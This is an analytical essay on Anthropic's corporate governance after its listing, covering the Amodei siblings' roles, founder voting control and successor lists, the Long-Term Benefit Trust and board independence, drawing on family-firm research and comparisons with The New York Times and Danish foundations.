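Daniela works for Dario as Anthropic's president, but she also chairs the board that supervises him and can dismiss him. Besides voting, a chair shapes the agenda and influences how much time and information the directors get for each subject.

Suppose a manager tells Daniela that Dario has cut a safety test from three weeks to one. An independent chair would be more likely to tell the board but less likely to have heard about it, because employees rarely bring such problems to someone who visits a few times a year. As chair, Daniela is therefore better informed but has more reasons to keep a problem private.

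Some of those reasons have nothing to do with kinship. Daniela runs the executive team, so an investigation of a rushed test could expose her own mistakes as well as her brother's. Any president who chaired the board would face that conflict, but being his sister adds altruism bias. Still, many American companies let the chief executive chair the board. Compared with that, having his sister as chair at least adds a second person who can refuse to go along with him.

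A little more than four years after founding, half of the founders in Wasserman's data had lost the chief executive's job, and boards had initiated 73% of those changes. Dario has kept the job for almost six years. That is weak evidence that his sister has protected him, because Anthropic's enormous growth could also explain his tenure, as could the fact that outside investors elected only one director before the listing.

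The Trust's four directors could remove Dario without Daniela's vote, but she can influence them earlier, while they are still finding out whether there is anything to discuss.

### What five other founders change

The other founders can reduce the risk of the siblings acting as one, but only if they judge for themselves. Suppose each founder has a 60% chance of objecting to a dangerous release, and a single objection stops it. The table uses invented figures to show the chance that nobody objects.

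| Who examines the release | Everyone judges independently | The siblings always agree, and the others judge independently | Everyone always agrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The siblings | 16% | 40% | 40% |
| The siblings and one other founder | 6.4% | 16% | 40% |
| The siblings and five other founders | 0.16% | 0.41% | 40% |

If only the siblings check for a danger, their closeness raises the chance of missing it from 16% to 40%. If five independent founders also check, the siblings' closeness hardly matters. But if all seven think alike, the other five don't reduce the chance of missing the danger.

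Anthropic's founders are probably somewhere between those extremes. Some of them met more than a decade ago, and they left OpenAI together over similar concerns, so they may share blind spots. Some may also work under Daniela. But each has an equal vote in the Founder LLC and is wealthy, so they can argue with the chief executive at less personal risk than most employees.

The other five founders could also keep a family quarrel from paralysing the company. They know both Amodeis well enough to mediate, and they can settle a vote on which the siblings disagree. But they might also take sides. The siblings can each do their own job for a while without speaking, but a split among all seven founders could divide the research staff and break the company in two.

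### Signs that would separate the predictions

Outsiders cannot yet tell which danger is greater at Anthropic, but some observations would help.

| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The siblings act as one | Daniela supports Dario on disputed releases even when most unrelated executives object | She delays a release he wants, or takes a dispute with him to the board |
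| The siblings fall out | They build competing teams, fight over computing power, or lose staff in groups loyal to one of them | They disagree openly about a major decision, settle it, and keep working together |
| The other founders restrain them | The five sometimes outvote the siblings or make them change a plan | The five follow whatever the siblings have agreed, or split into camps when they disagree |

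Most of this evidence would be in board minutes, release records and internal messages, which outside researchers rarely see. The seven founders' public unity is hard to interpret because people who argue in private and then support the decision look the same to outsiders as people who never argue.

To judge whether kinship makes Daniela more lenient toward Dario, comparing her with his unrelated colleagues would be more useful than counting the siblings' disagreements. If she opposed 5% of his proposals and the other founders also opposed 5% after seeing the same evidence, there would be no sign that kinship made her more lenient. If the others opposed 20%, it would be worth finding out which proposals they opposed and she didn't.

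## Keeping control in the family, and choosing successors

Relatives who run a company may protect their control of it as well as each other. *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-Controlled Firms* (Gómez-Mejía, Haynes and colleagues, 2007) introduced the term "socioemotional wealth" for the non-financial value a family gets from its firm, including control, identity, reputation and the wish to pass the firm on. For example, a family with its name on a brewery may turn down a very good price because selling would end its standing in the town.

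Altruism bias concerns a person, unlike socioemotional wealth, which concerns the firm. A father who keeps an idle son on the payroll out of love shows altruism bias. If he then dismisses the son because customers have started to laugh at the family, he is protecting socioemotional wealth, in this case the family's reputation, at the son's expense.

Stewardship theory is more flattering. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) describes managers who identify with an organisation's goals and would rather serve those goals than themselves. Some scholars think many families behave this way, looking after a business for its employees, its customers and the next generation. The theory also predicts that close supervision can do harm, because devoted managers may take it as distrust.

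Anthropic justifies its founders' power as stewardship. In the draft filing described by Ya Libnan, the company calls its seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warns investors that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term.

In most years, nobody could tell a family acting as the firm's steward from one that simply loves being in charge. Both refuse to sell, plan decades ahead and worry about the firm's good name. They differ when someone else would serve the firm's purpose better, because a steward would then step aside.

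In *Stewardship or Agency?*, Le Breton-Miller, Miller and Lester (2011) studied Fortune 1000 companies to try to work out which families act as stewards rather than serve themselves. Self-serving behaviour was more common where the family had more relatives in senior posts and more votes. Two siblings among seven founders are a fairly light family presence by that standard, although they hold the two top jobs.

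### Olive mills that stayed independent

Gómez-Mejía, Haynes and colleagues studied 1,237 olive oil mills in southern Spain over 54 years. The owners could join a cooperative, which lowered their business risk but ended the family's control of its mill, or stay independent and keep control, with a much greater risk of poor results.

The mill-owning families tended not to join, although economists had usually described families as cautious owners who have much of their money in one company and so would be expected to join quickly. Their reluctance was greatest while the founding family both owned and managed the mill, and it weakened as ownership spread to more distant relatives and hired managers took over. The same families avoided other risky business decisions, but they accepted this risk because avoiding it would have meant giving up control.

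The study did not measure what the families felt about their mills. Some may have doubted that the cooperative would be well managed, or expected to make more money alone. An owner with no relatives might also resent taking orders from a committee. But the pattern lasted for half a century and varied with the family's involvement, as one would expect if attachment to the mills mattered.

Anthropic's founders still manage it, and the mills were most reluctant to give up control at that stage. The analogy suggests that the Amodeis would accept considerable financial risk to keep control, but we can't infer from it how they would use that control.

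### Family companies that polluted less

The best evidence that a family's attachment to its company can help outsiders comes from a study of pollution. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 listed American companies that had to report their emissions to the government between 1998 and 2002. Family-controlled companies had better environmental records than the others, and the difference was largest for companies whose operations were concentrated in one area.

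The proposed explanation is that a family living near its factory cares what the neighbours think, because people will blame the family by name if the river smells. The benefit did not depend on having a relative as chief executive, and it persisted when one person was both chief executive and chair.

Among companies without a controlling family, environmental records were worse where the chief executive owned more stock. This fits the earlier argument that a larger stake can lead managers to act against outsiders' interests, because shareholders pay for safeguards that protect other people. Family control seems to have provided a motive to protect the environment that stock ownership did not.

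The result may have explanations other than family sentiment. A family that expects to own a factory for forty years has more reason to fear a lawsuit thirty years from now than an owner who plans to sell sooner. The family may also have inherited a cleaner line of business. The study adjusted for differences between companies, but family ownership was not randomly assigned, so differences it didn't measure could still affect the result.

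The finding is encouraging for a safety mission because pollution, like a dangerous AI model, harms people who own no shares. But the local pattern is a reason for caution, because an AI model's victims could be anywhere and might never learn which lab was responsible. AI researchers' equivalent of neighbours may be the colleagues and friends whose respect they want. Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, spent years directing charitable money to AI safety before he joined Anthropic, so the family could lose friends as well as customers over a reckless release. Those friends might also be forgiving because they have known the family for so long.

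Socioemotional wealth explains both why families took a financial risk and why they polluted less. A concept that fits such different results needs to be measured directly, but Miller and Le Breton-Miller complained in *Deconstructing Socioemotional Wealth* (2014) that researchers usually infer it from the size of the family's stake. They distinguished families who put their own control and comfort first from families whose pride depends on treating employees and the community well. The mill owners could belong to either group, while the families with cleaner factories seem more like the second.

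### When the mission would require giving up the company

Attachment could make a lab's leaders defend its safety mission even when they would have to give up a lot to do so. They have told their friends, their staff and each other that the company exists to make AI safe, and dropping a safeguard would make them feel like frauds. Attachment could also lead them to believe that only they can be trusted with the mission, and to see any threat to their control as a threat to the world.

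In a hypothetical case, a brother and sister run a lab whose newest model has turned out to be hard to control. They can release it on schedule, pause alone for a year, or merge with a more careful rival. Merging would end the race between the two companies, but the rival would run the merged lab and both siblings would leave.

| Choice | Expected harm to the public | Lost profit | Who is in charge afterwards |
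| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release on schedule | 100 | None | The siblings |
| Pause alone for a year | 80 | $20 billion | The siblings |
| Merge with the rival | 50 | None | The rival's leaders |

Leaders who cared only about harm to the public would merge. Suppose instead that the leaders also value keeping control at 40, in the same units as the harm. For them, merging is now a loss of 50 + 40 = 90 and pausing is a loss of 80, so they pause. They give up $20 billion, and the public bears 30 more units of expected harm than it would have under a merger. Giving up a large sum is therefore good evidence that leaders care about more than money, but weak evidence that they would put the mission before their own control.

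Kinship can change the brother's decision. If control is worth 20 to him and he thinks only of himself, his loss from the merger is 70 and he accepts it. His sister would also lose her position, which is worth 20 to her. If he gives her loss a weight of 0.7, as in the earlier examples, his total loss becomes 50 + 20 + 14 = 84, and he prefers to pause. Neither sibling has done anything underhand, and each could honestly say they were thinking of someone else.

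The siblings could also refuse for a good reason. Perhaps they know that the rival's leaders cut corners, and expect 90 units of harm from the merged lab. They would then choose to pause even if they didn't value control. Outsiders would see the same decision and hear the same explanation in either case.

To test whether the siblings object to the rival or to stepping down, the board could offer them a merger in which they choose the new leaders but cannot choose themselves or a relative. If they accept, they were probably worried about the rival. If they reject every candidate, they most likely cannot imagine the mission continuing without them.

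Something like this nearly happened in November 2023. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it approached Dario Amodei about replacing him and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but Amodei declined. The merger would have put him in charge of a larger lab, so his refusal is evidence against the idea that he wants control for its own sake. The evidence is weak, because OpenAI's staff were in revolt, its investors were furious, and a chief executive could turn down that job for many reasons.

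OpenAI had tried to settle the question in advance by promising, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. A promise like this is easier to make honestly years ahead, when nobody knows who will lose their job because of it. But the people who must honour it also decide whether the rival is careful enough to qualify, which makes it easier to break.

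### Heirs and hired chief executives

A family that wants to keep control of its company eventually has to choose a successor. A simple comparison of companies that appointed heirs with companies that hired outsiders would be misleading, because families may pass thriving businesses to heirs and hire professionals to rescue failing ones. The heirs would then look like better managers than they were.

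Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2007), in *Inside the Family Firm*, got around this by using the sex of the departing chief executive's first-born child. They studied more than 5,000 successions at Danish companies and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Parents do not choose whether their first child is a boy or a girl, so the two groups of companies should be alike on average.
2. Danish business owners nevertheless preferred sons. A relative took over in about 39% of cases when the first child was a boy and 29% when it was a girl.
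3. If profits fall further in the first group after the succession, the extra family successors are the likely cause.
4. Dividing the difference in profits by the difference in family successions gives the effect of appointing a relative.

For example, suppose return on assets fell by 0.4 percentage points more in companies with a first-born son. Only about one company in ten (9.6%) appointed a relative because of the child's sex, so those companies must account for the whole difference. Dividing 0.4 by 0.096 gives a fall of about 4.2 points for each of them. The actual estimate was a fall of at least four points, much larger than a simple comparison shows.

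The method works only if the child's sex affects profits solely through the choice of successor. A father might run his business differently for years because he expects a son to inherit it, which would weaken the conclusion. The result also applies to families whose choice of successor depended on having a boy, and is little evidence about cases where a daughter was so able that she would have taken over anyway.

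The damage was greatest in fast-growing industries, in larger companies and in companies with highly skilled workforces. An AI lab has all three characteristics. But the study measured profitability, so applying it to safety means assuming that someone who lacks the ability to run a company well will probably also be slower to understand a warning from its engineers.

In *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, Pérez-González (2006) found a similar pattern among 335 changes of chief executive at listed American companies. Companies did worse when the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the old one, to a founder or to a large shareholder. The poor results were concentrated where the relative had not attended a selective college. This suggests that the harm comes mainly from choosing among too few candidates, and that a capable relative need not be a bad appointment.

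Daniela would count as a family successor under Pérez-González's definition if she replaced Dario, and so would her husband. But she helped found the company and already runs its daily operations, so she is very unlike a son who becomes chief executive at 28. The Danish estimate is even less informative about her, because its method detects only successions that depended on the departing executive's children. Neither study can show whether a sister with six years' experience would do better or worse than an outsider.

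The board would make that appointment. If all seven seats were full, Daniela would need the support of at least one director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, even if her brother and the third founder-elected director supported her. The safety mission could suffer if the directors never seriously considered anyone else, because the obvious candidate was chairing their meetings.

### The founders' confidential lists

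The founders have more freedom in choosing who inherits their votes. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Anthropic's filing lets each of the seven name successors in a ranked, confidential list. The successors would presumably take the founders' places in the Founder LLC, which directs the Class F share and its 50.1% of the general vote. If the first person on a list had died or did not want the role, the next could take it.

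It is unclear who is eligible, whether relatives are excluded, and whether the other founders, the board or the Trust can object to a person listed. These rules are the most important feature of the lists because they determine whether family influence can outlast the siblings.

If relatives were eligible and nobody could object, Dario could name Karnofsky as his successor and Daniela could name an adult cousin as hers. After both siblings had left, two related people would still hold two of the seven votes, with the same chance of deciding the result as the siblings have now. Relatives who love them would have chosen them, and unlike the Amodeis, neither would have had to found a successful company to get a vote. The Danish evidence is most relevant to an arrangement like this.

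A rule that excludes relatives but not friends could bring only a modest gain. The whistleblowing experiments showed that people are nearly as reluctant to report a close friend as a close relative. Founders could also replace a sister with their most loyal deputy, whom the rule would not exclude.

A right to object would help only if the objector knew enough about the candidate to use it. The other founders would know the candidate well but might not want to insult a dying colleague by rejecting her husband. The Trust would find it easier to refuse, but it would then be influencing who sits on the one body meant to balance its power. Requiring both to agree would exclude more bad candidates but risk leaving seats empty.

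Keeping the successor lists confidential prevents ambitious employees from competing for a place on them, and lets a founder quietly remove someone whose judgment has proved disappointing. If the lists were public, a founder might keep a brother-in-law on one to avoid a family argument. But secrecy means that outsiders would not notice if several founders had named their spouses, or if all seven had named the same small circle of friends. Outsiders would presumably learn a successor's name only when that person took a seat.

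Helping to start Anthropic does not automatically bring a place in the LLC. Ben Mann has been at the company since its founding in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental arm, and Anthropic still calls him a co-founder. Yet Dina reports that a footnote in the filing excludes him from the LLC and from any say over the Class F share. Someone like Mann, who has long experience of the company and is not a member of the Amodei family, would be a natural successor.

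According to the same footnote, Mann is neither a member of the LLC nor a "Continuing Founder". Because the footnote lists the two separately, a person might be able to hold one status without the other. A majority of continuing founders directs the share, so a successor who became only a member might have no vote. That would greatly reduce what a founder could pass on.

Votes and wealth can also go to different people. A founder's children could inherit billions of dollars' worth of shares that the founder does not give away, without getting a place in the LLC. An unrelated successor could get the vote without owning much stock. Control would then be even more separate from ownership than it is today, and the successor would be motivated almost entirely by conviction and reputation.

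### How long the founders' control could last

Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and the Trust to take over once enough of them have left. If successors do not count, the Class F share lapses after the LLC falls below three founders. A simple calculation of how long that might take assumes that each founder has the same chance of leaving every year, independently of the others, and ignores the 90-day delay before the share lapses.

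| Chance that a founder leaves in any one year | Share has lapsed within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.3% | 4% | 16% |
| 5% | 10% | 51% | 83% |
| 10% | 54% | 96% | More than 99% |

All seven founders stayed for almost the first six years. That would happen about 1% of the time if each had a 10% chance of leaving each year, 12% of the time at 5%, and 44% of the time at 2%. The lower rows of the table therefore fit poorly with the founders' record so far, although people with billions of dollars and growing children may not keep working at the same pace. Founders who quarrel might also leave together, which would end the arrangement sooner than the table implies.

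If successors do count, the figures no longer apply, and the Trust might wait forever.

After the share lapsed, the Trust would still elect four of the seven directors, but it would have more influence because whoever elects the other three would be less united. Seven people who know each other well can easily agree on three directors, whereas thousands of public shareholders have to organise a campaign. If the terms were staggered so that one of their three seats came up each year, the shareholders would also need three annual meetings to replace all of those directors.

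The risk of the Trust being overruled would probably fall too once the founders had left. Someone else would then have to lead the employees against it, if the rules still allowed an override.

The Trust's members serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by loops. Family ties don't affect who succeeds them. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; national security expert Richard Fontaine; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A group that chooses its own members can preserve a purpose for a long time, but it can also drift, because each generation tends to pick people it gets along with.

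Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, ending founder control could reduce the risk from personal loyalty but also remove the people who best understood the danger. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, so some of the founders' judgment will persist after they leave.

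Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its special share. KSL reports that even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is weak because the law gives directors great freedom in balancing that purpose against profit, and a new holder of the share could choose directors who shared its view of that balance.

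### A newspaper family

Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's shares in part to those of The New York Times, where one family has protected a public purpose for more than a century. Adolph Ochs bought the newspaper in 1896, and his descendants, the Ochs-Sulzbergers, keep control through a trust that holds more than 90% of the company's Class B shares. Those shares elect about 70% of the directors but make up less than 1% of the company's stock. The family also owns ordinary shares, but the gap between voting power and ownership is still very large, as it is at Anthropic.

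The trust's stated aim is to keep the newspaper independent, "free of ulterior influence" and devoted to the public welfare. Pursuing that aim has sometimes cost the relatives money. When advertising collapsed, the company stopped its dividend in 2009 and borrowed $250 million at a high interest rate from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim. The family lost income for several years but kept control, as the mill owners might have done.

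The way The New York Times chooses its leaders partly answers the Danish objection to heirs. A. G. Sulzberger, Ochs's great-great-grandson, was chosen over two cousins and became publisher in 2018. The chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, is not a relative. The family keeps the job of protecting the newspaper's independence and hires a professional to run the business. A lab could similarly have a founder's relative help protect its mission while someone unrelated decides on staff, budgets and launches.

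The Sulzbergers make family control look good because their arrangement survived. The Bancroft family controlled Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, through special shares for decades, then sold it to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation in 2007. The Grahams sold The Washington Post to Jeff Bezos in 2013. Special votes let a family refuse an offer, but the next generation has to want to. As the family grows, each member is less involved in the company and often needs the money more.

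### Companies that belong to foundations

Danish founders have often given their companies to industrial foundations, which have no owners. A foundation's board must follow a charter, which usually requires it to look after the company and give surplus money to good causes. A government agency supervises the foundation. The founder normally cannot take the gift back, and the founder's children cannot inherit it.

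Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is the best-known example. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company and holds about 77% of the votes. In 2025, after the company lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the foundation used its votes to push out the chair and the other independent directors and install its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company.

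Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) examined companies like this one in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*. Foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. The companies borrowed less, scored higher on a measure of long-term behaviour and were more likely to survive. Advocates of foundation ownership often say that such companies are six times as likely as others to last 40 years.

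Some of that difference probably comes from selection, since a founder is more likely to endow a foundation with a large, healthy company than a struggling one. Foundations also rarely sell, whereas many ordinary companies disappear because a competitor buys them, not because they fail. Foundation-owned companies would therefore have a higher survival rate even if they were no better managed.

Thomsen and his co-authors also found that foundations replaced managers less often. This stability could protect a chief executive who slows down a profitable product for safety reasons or one who has become careless, even if no relatives are involved. Removing the family from ownership therefore does not remove the leniency that comes from knowing someone for a long time.

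A foundation's separation from the company it owns seems to matter, since foundation directors who also run the company are supervising themselves. Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), found that foundation-owned Danish companies performed better when the foundation's board was more separate from company management.

OpenAI has the closest equivalent among AI labs. Stokel-Walker reports that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

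Anthropic's Trust has no financial stake in the company and elects only a majority of the board. Unlike a Danish foundation that relies on dividends to fund hospitals, it would lose no income if the company paused. It also lacks the outside supervisor that Danish law provides, so no government agency would be responsible for checking whether the trustees kept choosing their friends as successors.

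An AI lab's survival doesn't necessarily mean it has served a safety mission. A foundation that keeps an insulin maker in business for a century has probably served its purpose, since people will go on needing insulin. But an AI lab might serve its purpose best by closing, merging or handing its work to someone more careful, and a structure built to last would make that harder.

The Ochs-Sulzberger trust addresses this situation by requiring its trustees to vote against any deal that would end their control, unless they decide that the deal would serve the newspaper's purpose better. The people who would lose power still make the decision, so their attachment to control could distort it. But under the clause, control is a means to that purpose, and the trustees must compare the two when an offer arrives. A similar rule for the Founder LLC would require the Amodeis and their colleagues to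 explain why they should block a safer merger.

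## What independent directors change

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's four directors could together replace Anthropic's chief executive if the Trust fills all its board seats. But votes are of little use to directors who don't want to upset the person they supervise, or who never hear that anything has gone wrong.

Independence can mean at least three things. A director has formal independence if they have no job at the company and no family or significant business ties to it, which is roughly what stock exchanges require. Social independence means having no friendship or shared past that would make it painful to oppose the chief executive. Independence of appointment means that the people the director supervises did not choose the director and cannot remove them.

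A director can have any one of these without the other two. In the following invented examples, a brother and sister run the lab.

| Director | Formal | Social | Appointment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The brother's college roommate, now a professor, whom the siblings chose and can remove | Yes | No | No |
| An executive at the lab's main chip supplier, who had never met the siblings before they chose her | No | Yes | No |
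| The siblings' uncle, an engineer whom outside investors elected and only they can remove | No | No | Yes |

The professor would count as independent on any stock exchange. But if he learned that his roommate's sister had hidden a failed safety test, he would have to act against a family he has known for thirty years, and that family could then remove him from the board.

### Counting the outsiders

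Most research on boards measures only formal independence. Anderson and Reeb (2004), in *Board Composition*, studied 403 S&P 500 companies from 1992 to 1999. Independent directors held about 61% of board seats at companies without a founding family and about 44% at family firms. The most valuable companies were family firms where independent directors balanced the relatives on the board. Family firms with few independent directors performed significantly worse than non-family firms. Anderson and Reeb also found signs that families try to limit the number of independent directors, while large outside shareholders try to raise it.

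Anthropic looks fairly good by this measure. In early October 2026 it had six directors: the two Amodeis, three outsiders elected by the Trust, and an investor's representative. The Trust's directors alone made up half the board, and would make up 57% if the Trust filled its fourth seat. A board of two relatives and four outsiders is close to the balance that did best in the S&P 500.

Other studies are less encouraging. Dalton, Daily and two co-authors (1998) pooled 54 studies of board composition and found almost no relation between the share of outside directors and financial performance. Klein, Shapiro and Young (2005) studied 263 listed Canadian companies and found that board independence brought no benefit overall and was associated with lower value in family-owned firms. Bammens, Voordeckers and Van Gils (2011) reviewed research on boards in family businesses, most of them private,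 and found conflicting results on the link between outside directors and performance.

The difference between private and listed firms makes sense if independent directors mainly protect small shareholders from the family. A private firm may have no such shareholders, and its owners can ignore the board's advice. An AI lab's outside directors have to protect the public instead, and none of these studies measured how well directors do that.

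All of these comparisons can also mislead because companies choose their boards. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) argued that a chief executive with a strong record is hard to replace and can therefore bargain for a friendlier board. Suppose independent directors add 5 to the value of any company, and that without them strong companies are worth 120 and weak ones 100. If strong chief executives keep outsiders off their boards and shareholders force them onto the boards of weak companies, the companies with independent directors are worth 105 and the rest 120. A researcher would conclude that independent directors do harm. The opposite error is also possible, because a family with nothing to hide may welcome outsiders, which would make independent directors look more beneficial in the S&P 500 results than they are.

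Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) avoided this problem by studying how share prices changed when independent directors died suddenly, since no company chooses when that happens. Prices fell by 0.85% on average, so investors seem to value independent directors, though mostly for financial reasons.

### Friends and appointees

Hwang and Kim (2009) looked for social ties between chief executives and directors at America's 100 largest companies, such as having attended the same university, served in the same branch of the military, come from the same region or had a close acquaintance in common. By the usual legal test, 87% of boards were independent. Only 62% still qualified when Hwang and Kim stopped counting directors with several social ties to the chief executive as independent. The boards that still qualified paid the chief executive less and were more likely to dismiss one who performed badly.

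Anthropic's Trust began with close social ties to the founders. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, had worked with several of them at OpenAI. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who still chairs the Trust, had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded. Karnofsky was running a different organisation by the time Shah worked there, and the tie is not evidence that Shah would be lenient with anyone. But an independence test that covers only jobs, relatives and contracts would miss this kind of connection.

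In 2023, the people who knew most about AI safety were a small community, and many of them knew Anthropic's founders. Trustees the founders didn't know would have known less about the subject. The Trust has since moved toward such outsiders. Shah is the only founding trustee left, and the others are an economist, a national security expert and a physicist. They probably have fewer old friends at Anthropic than Christiano did, but he had spent years working on how to keep AI systems under control.

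Even the newest trustee had some history with Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Christopher Stubbs had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to AI models, including Claude. He was a customer's adviser rather than a friend, which is a much weaker tie than a shared past at OpenAI.

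*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) used a simpler measure, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Boards with a higher share paid chief executives more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results. Independent directors who had joined under the current chief executive behaved much like directors who were not independent.

A director who joined after the chief executive took office is a warning sign, because chief executives usually influence who joins. Dario has run Anthropic since its founding, so by this measure its whole outside board is suspect. The same is true of nearly any company still run by its founder, however its directors were chosen. For Anthropic, it is more useful to ask who chose each director.

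### Who can remove each director

Directors may hesitate to oppose the person who put them on the board, especially if that person can also remove them. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argued that independent directors at controlled companies have strong reasons to go along with the controller and almost none to resist. They proposed giving public investors a say in appointing and removing some directors, so that those directors would answer to someone other than the controller.

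By this argument, Anthropic's board has two kinds of directors. Whoever joins Dario and Daniela in the third founder-controlled seat would depend on the founders for re-election, even with no family ties and no shares. The Trust's four directors answer to people with no stake in the company. This arrangement is a version of what Bebchuk and Hamdani wanted, except that it is meant to protect the public as well as investors.

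So far, the Trust has made little use of its majority. It appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust now made up most of the board. Jay Kreps resigned the following month, ending that majority, and KSL named no replacement in its report on the filing in late October.

It is also unclear whether Dario can still break ties, because Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing. The tie-breaking rule would matter even with a full board. Suppose the board votes on whether to overrule a safety plan by Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, and she recuses herself. If one of the Trust's directors sides with Dario and the other director elected by the founders, the vote is 3–3. If the old rule survived, Dario could then decide the outcome, unless he was also found to have a conflict as Karnofsky's brother-in-law.

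### The chief executive's sister on the nominating committee

Most boards leave the choice of new directors to a nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control this choice, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, a body created to check the company's leaders, has power over the board. According to KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela, the chief executive's sister, on its nominating and governance committee, where she can help choose directors.

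Shivdasani and Yermack (1999) found that companies appointed fewer independent directors, and more directors with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Investors also reacted less favourably when these companies appointed an independent director. The study covered chief executives rather than their relatives. But Daniela is Anthropic's second most senior executive, so she would have reasons to prefer an undemanding board even if she and Dario were not related.

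Daniela's seat on the committee gives her less power than it would elsewhere, because the Trust elects its four directors regardless of what the committee thinks. But Zinner reports from the final prospectus that the committee learns in advance whom the trustees plan to appoint as new trustees. If they chose a retired regulator known for closing unsafe factories, Daniela could not veto the choice, but she could call two trustees she knows well and explain why the appointment would upset the staff. She might also warn them about a serious flaw in the candidate that nobody outside the industry would have noticed.

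At many companies, a governance committee recommends which directors serve on the other committees. If Anthropic follows that practice, Daniela's seat could let her help decide who reviews the safety of her brother's decisions.

### The safety committee and the lead director

Anthropic's board has a separate safety and risk committee, which no stock exchange requires. KSL reported in October that the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They do well on formal independence, because neither is a founder, a founder's relative or an employee, and on independence of appointment, because the Trust elected both.

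Their expertise is a weaker match. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company proves a product's safety to a regulator that can reject it. Liddell knows how governments work. Neither is an AI specialist, and they would probably struggle to tell whether a test for dangerous abilities was too easy. The committee also has only two members, so it has no majority if they disagree.

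Anthropic's lead independent director is Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. A lead independent director usually runs meetings of the outside directors without management and speaks for them to the chair. The role matters more than usual at Anthropic because the chair, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister. A manager worried about a rushed safety test could go to Hastings instead of her, but would have to know him well enough to trust him.

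In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Adams and Ferreira give a reason to keep a board friendly. A chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice but also makes it easier for them to overrule him, so he may tell a tough board less. If Dario spoke freely only in front of people he trusted, replacing Daniela with a stranger could leave the other directors with less information. This is a reason to have some insiders at board meetings, but they need not chair the meetings or choose the directors.

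### Who chooses the trustees

The directors' independence depends on the trustees' independence. Anthropic's board, on which Dario and Daniela both sat, chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees now choose their successors by majority vote and, Anthropic has said, in consultation with the company. They can reappoint each other any number of times.

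When the Trust is small, these choices depend on very few people. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that the Trust was down to three members. Two people were then enough to choose a new trustee, and presumably a new director. The body meant to balance the founders was therefore unusually small while Anthropic was preparing their special votes. Stubbs joined the Trust in October, leaving one seat vacant.

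The trustees receive no shares but earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg and Pau. A salary that doesn't rise with the share price gives them no reason to favour profit. It could still make them reluctant to cause trouble if they thought their colleagues might not reappoint them.

Future jobs at the company may be a bigger temptation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that he went easy on the company as a trustee. But if a trustee earns $300,000 a year and sees a 5% chance of a job at the company worth $10 million, that chance is worth $500,000, more than a year's pay. The trustee would lose it by angering the founders. Barring trustees from working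 for Anthropic for several years after they leave would largely remove the problem.

### What the trustees can see and do

The trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, according to Weinberg and Pau. Besides giving them advance notice of some major actions, Anthropic was required by earlier versions of its responsible scaling policy to consult them on changes to that policy and to share with them its reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards. So the trustees can learn a good deal, but most of it comes from the managers whose work they would be judging.

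The trustees also have limited time, since at least three of the four have other jobs. A part-time trustee can read a forty-page safety report but may not notice that the most worrying test from the previous report is missing. One full-time trustee who talked regularly to engineers could notice much more.

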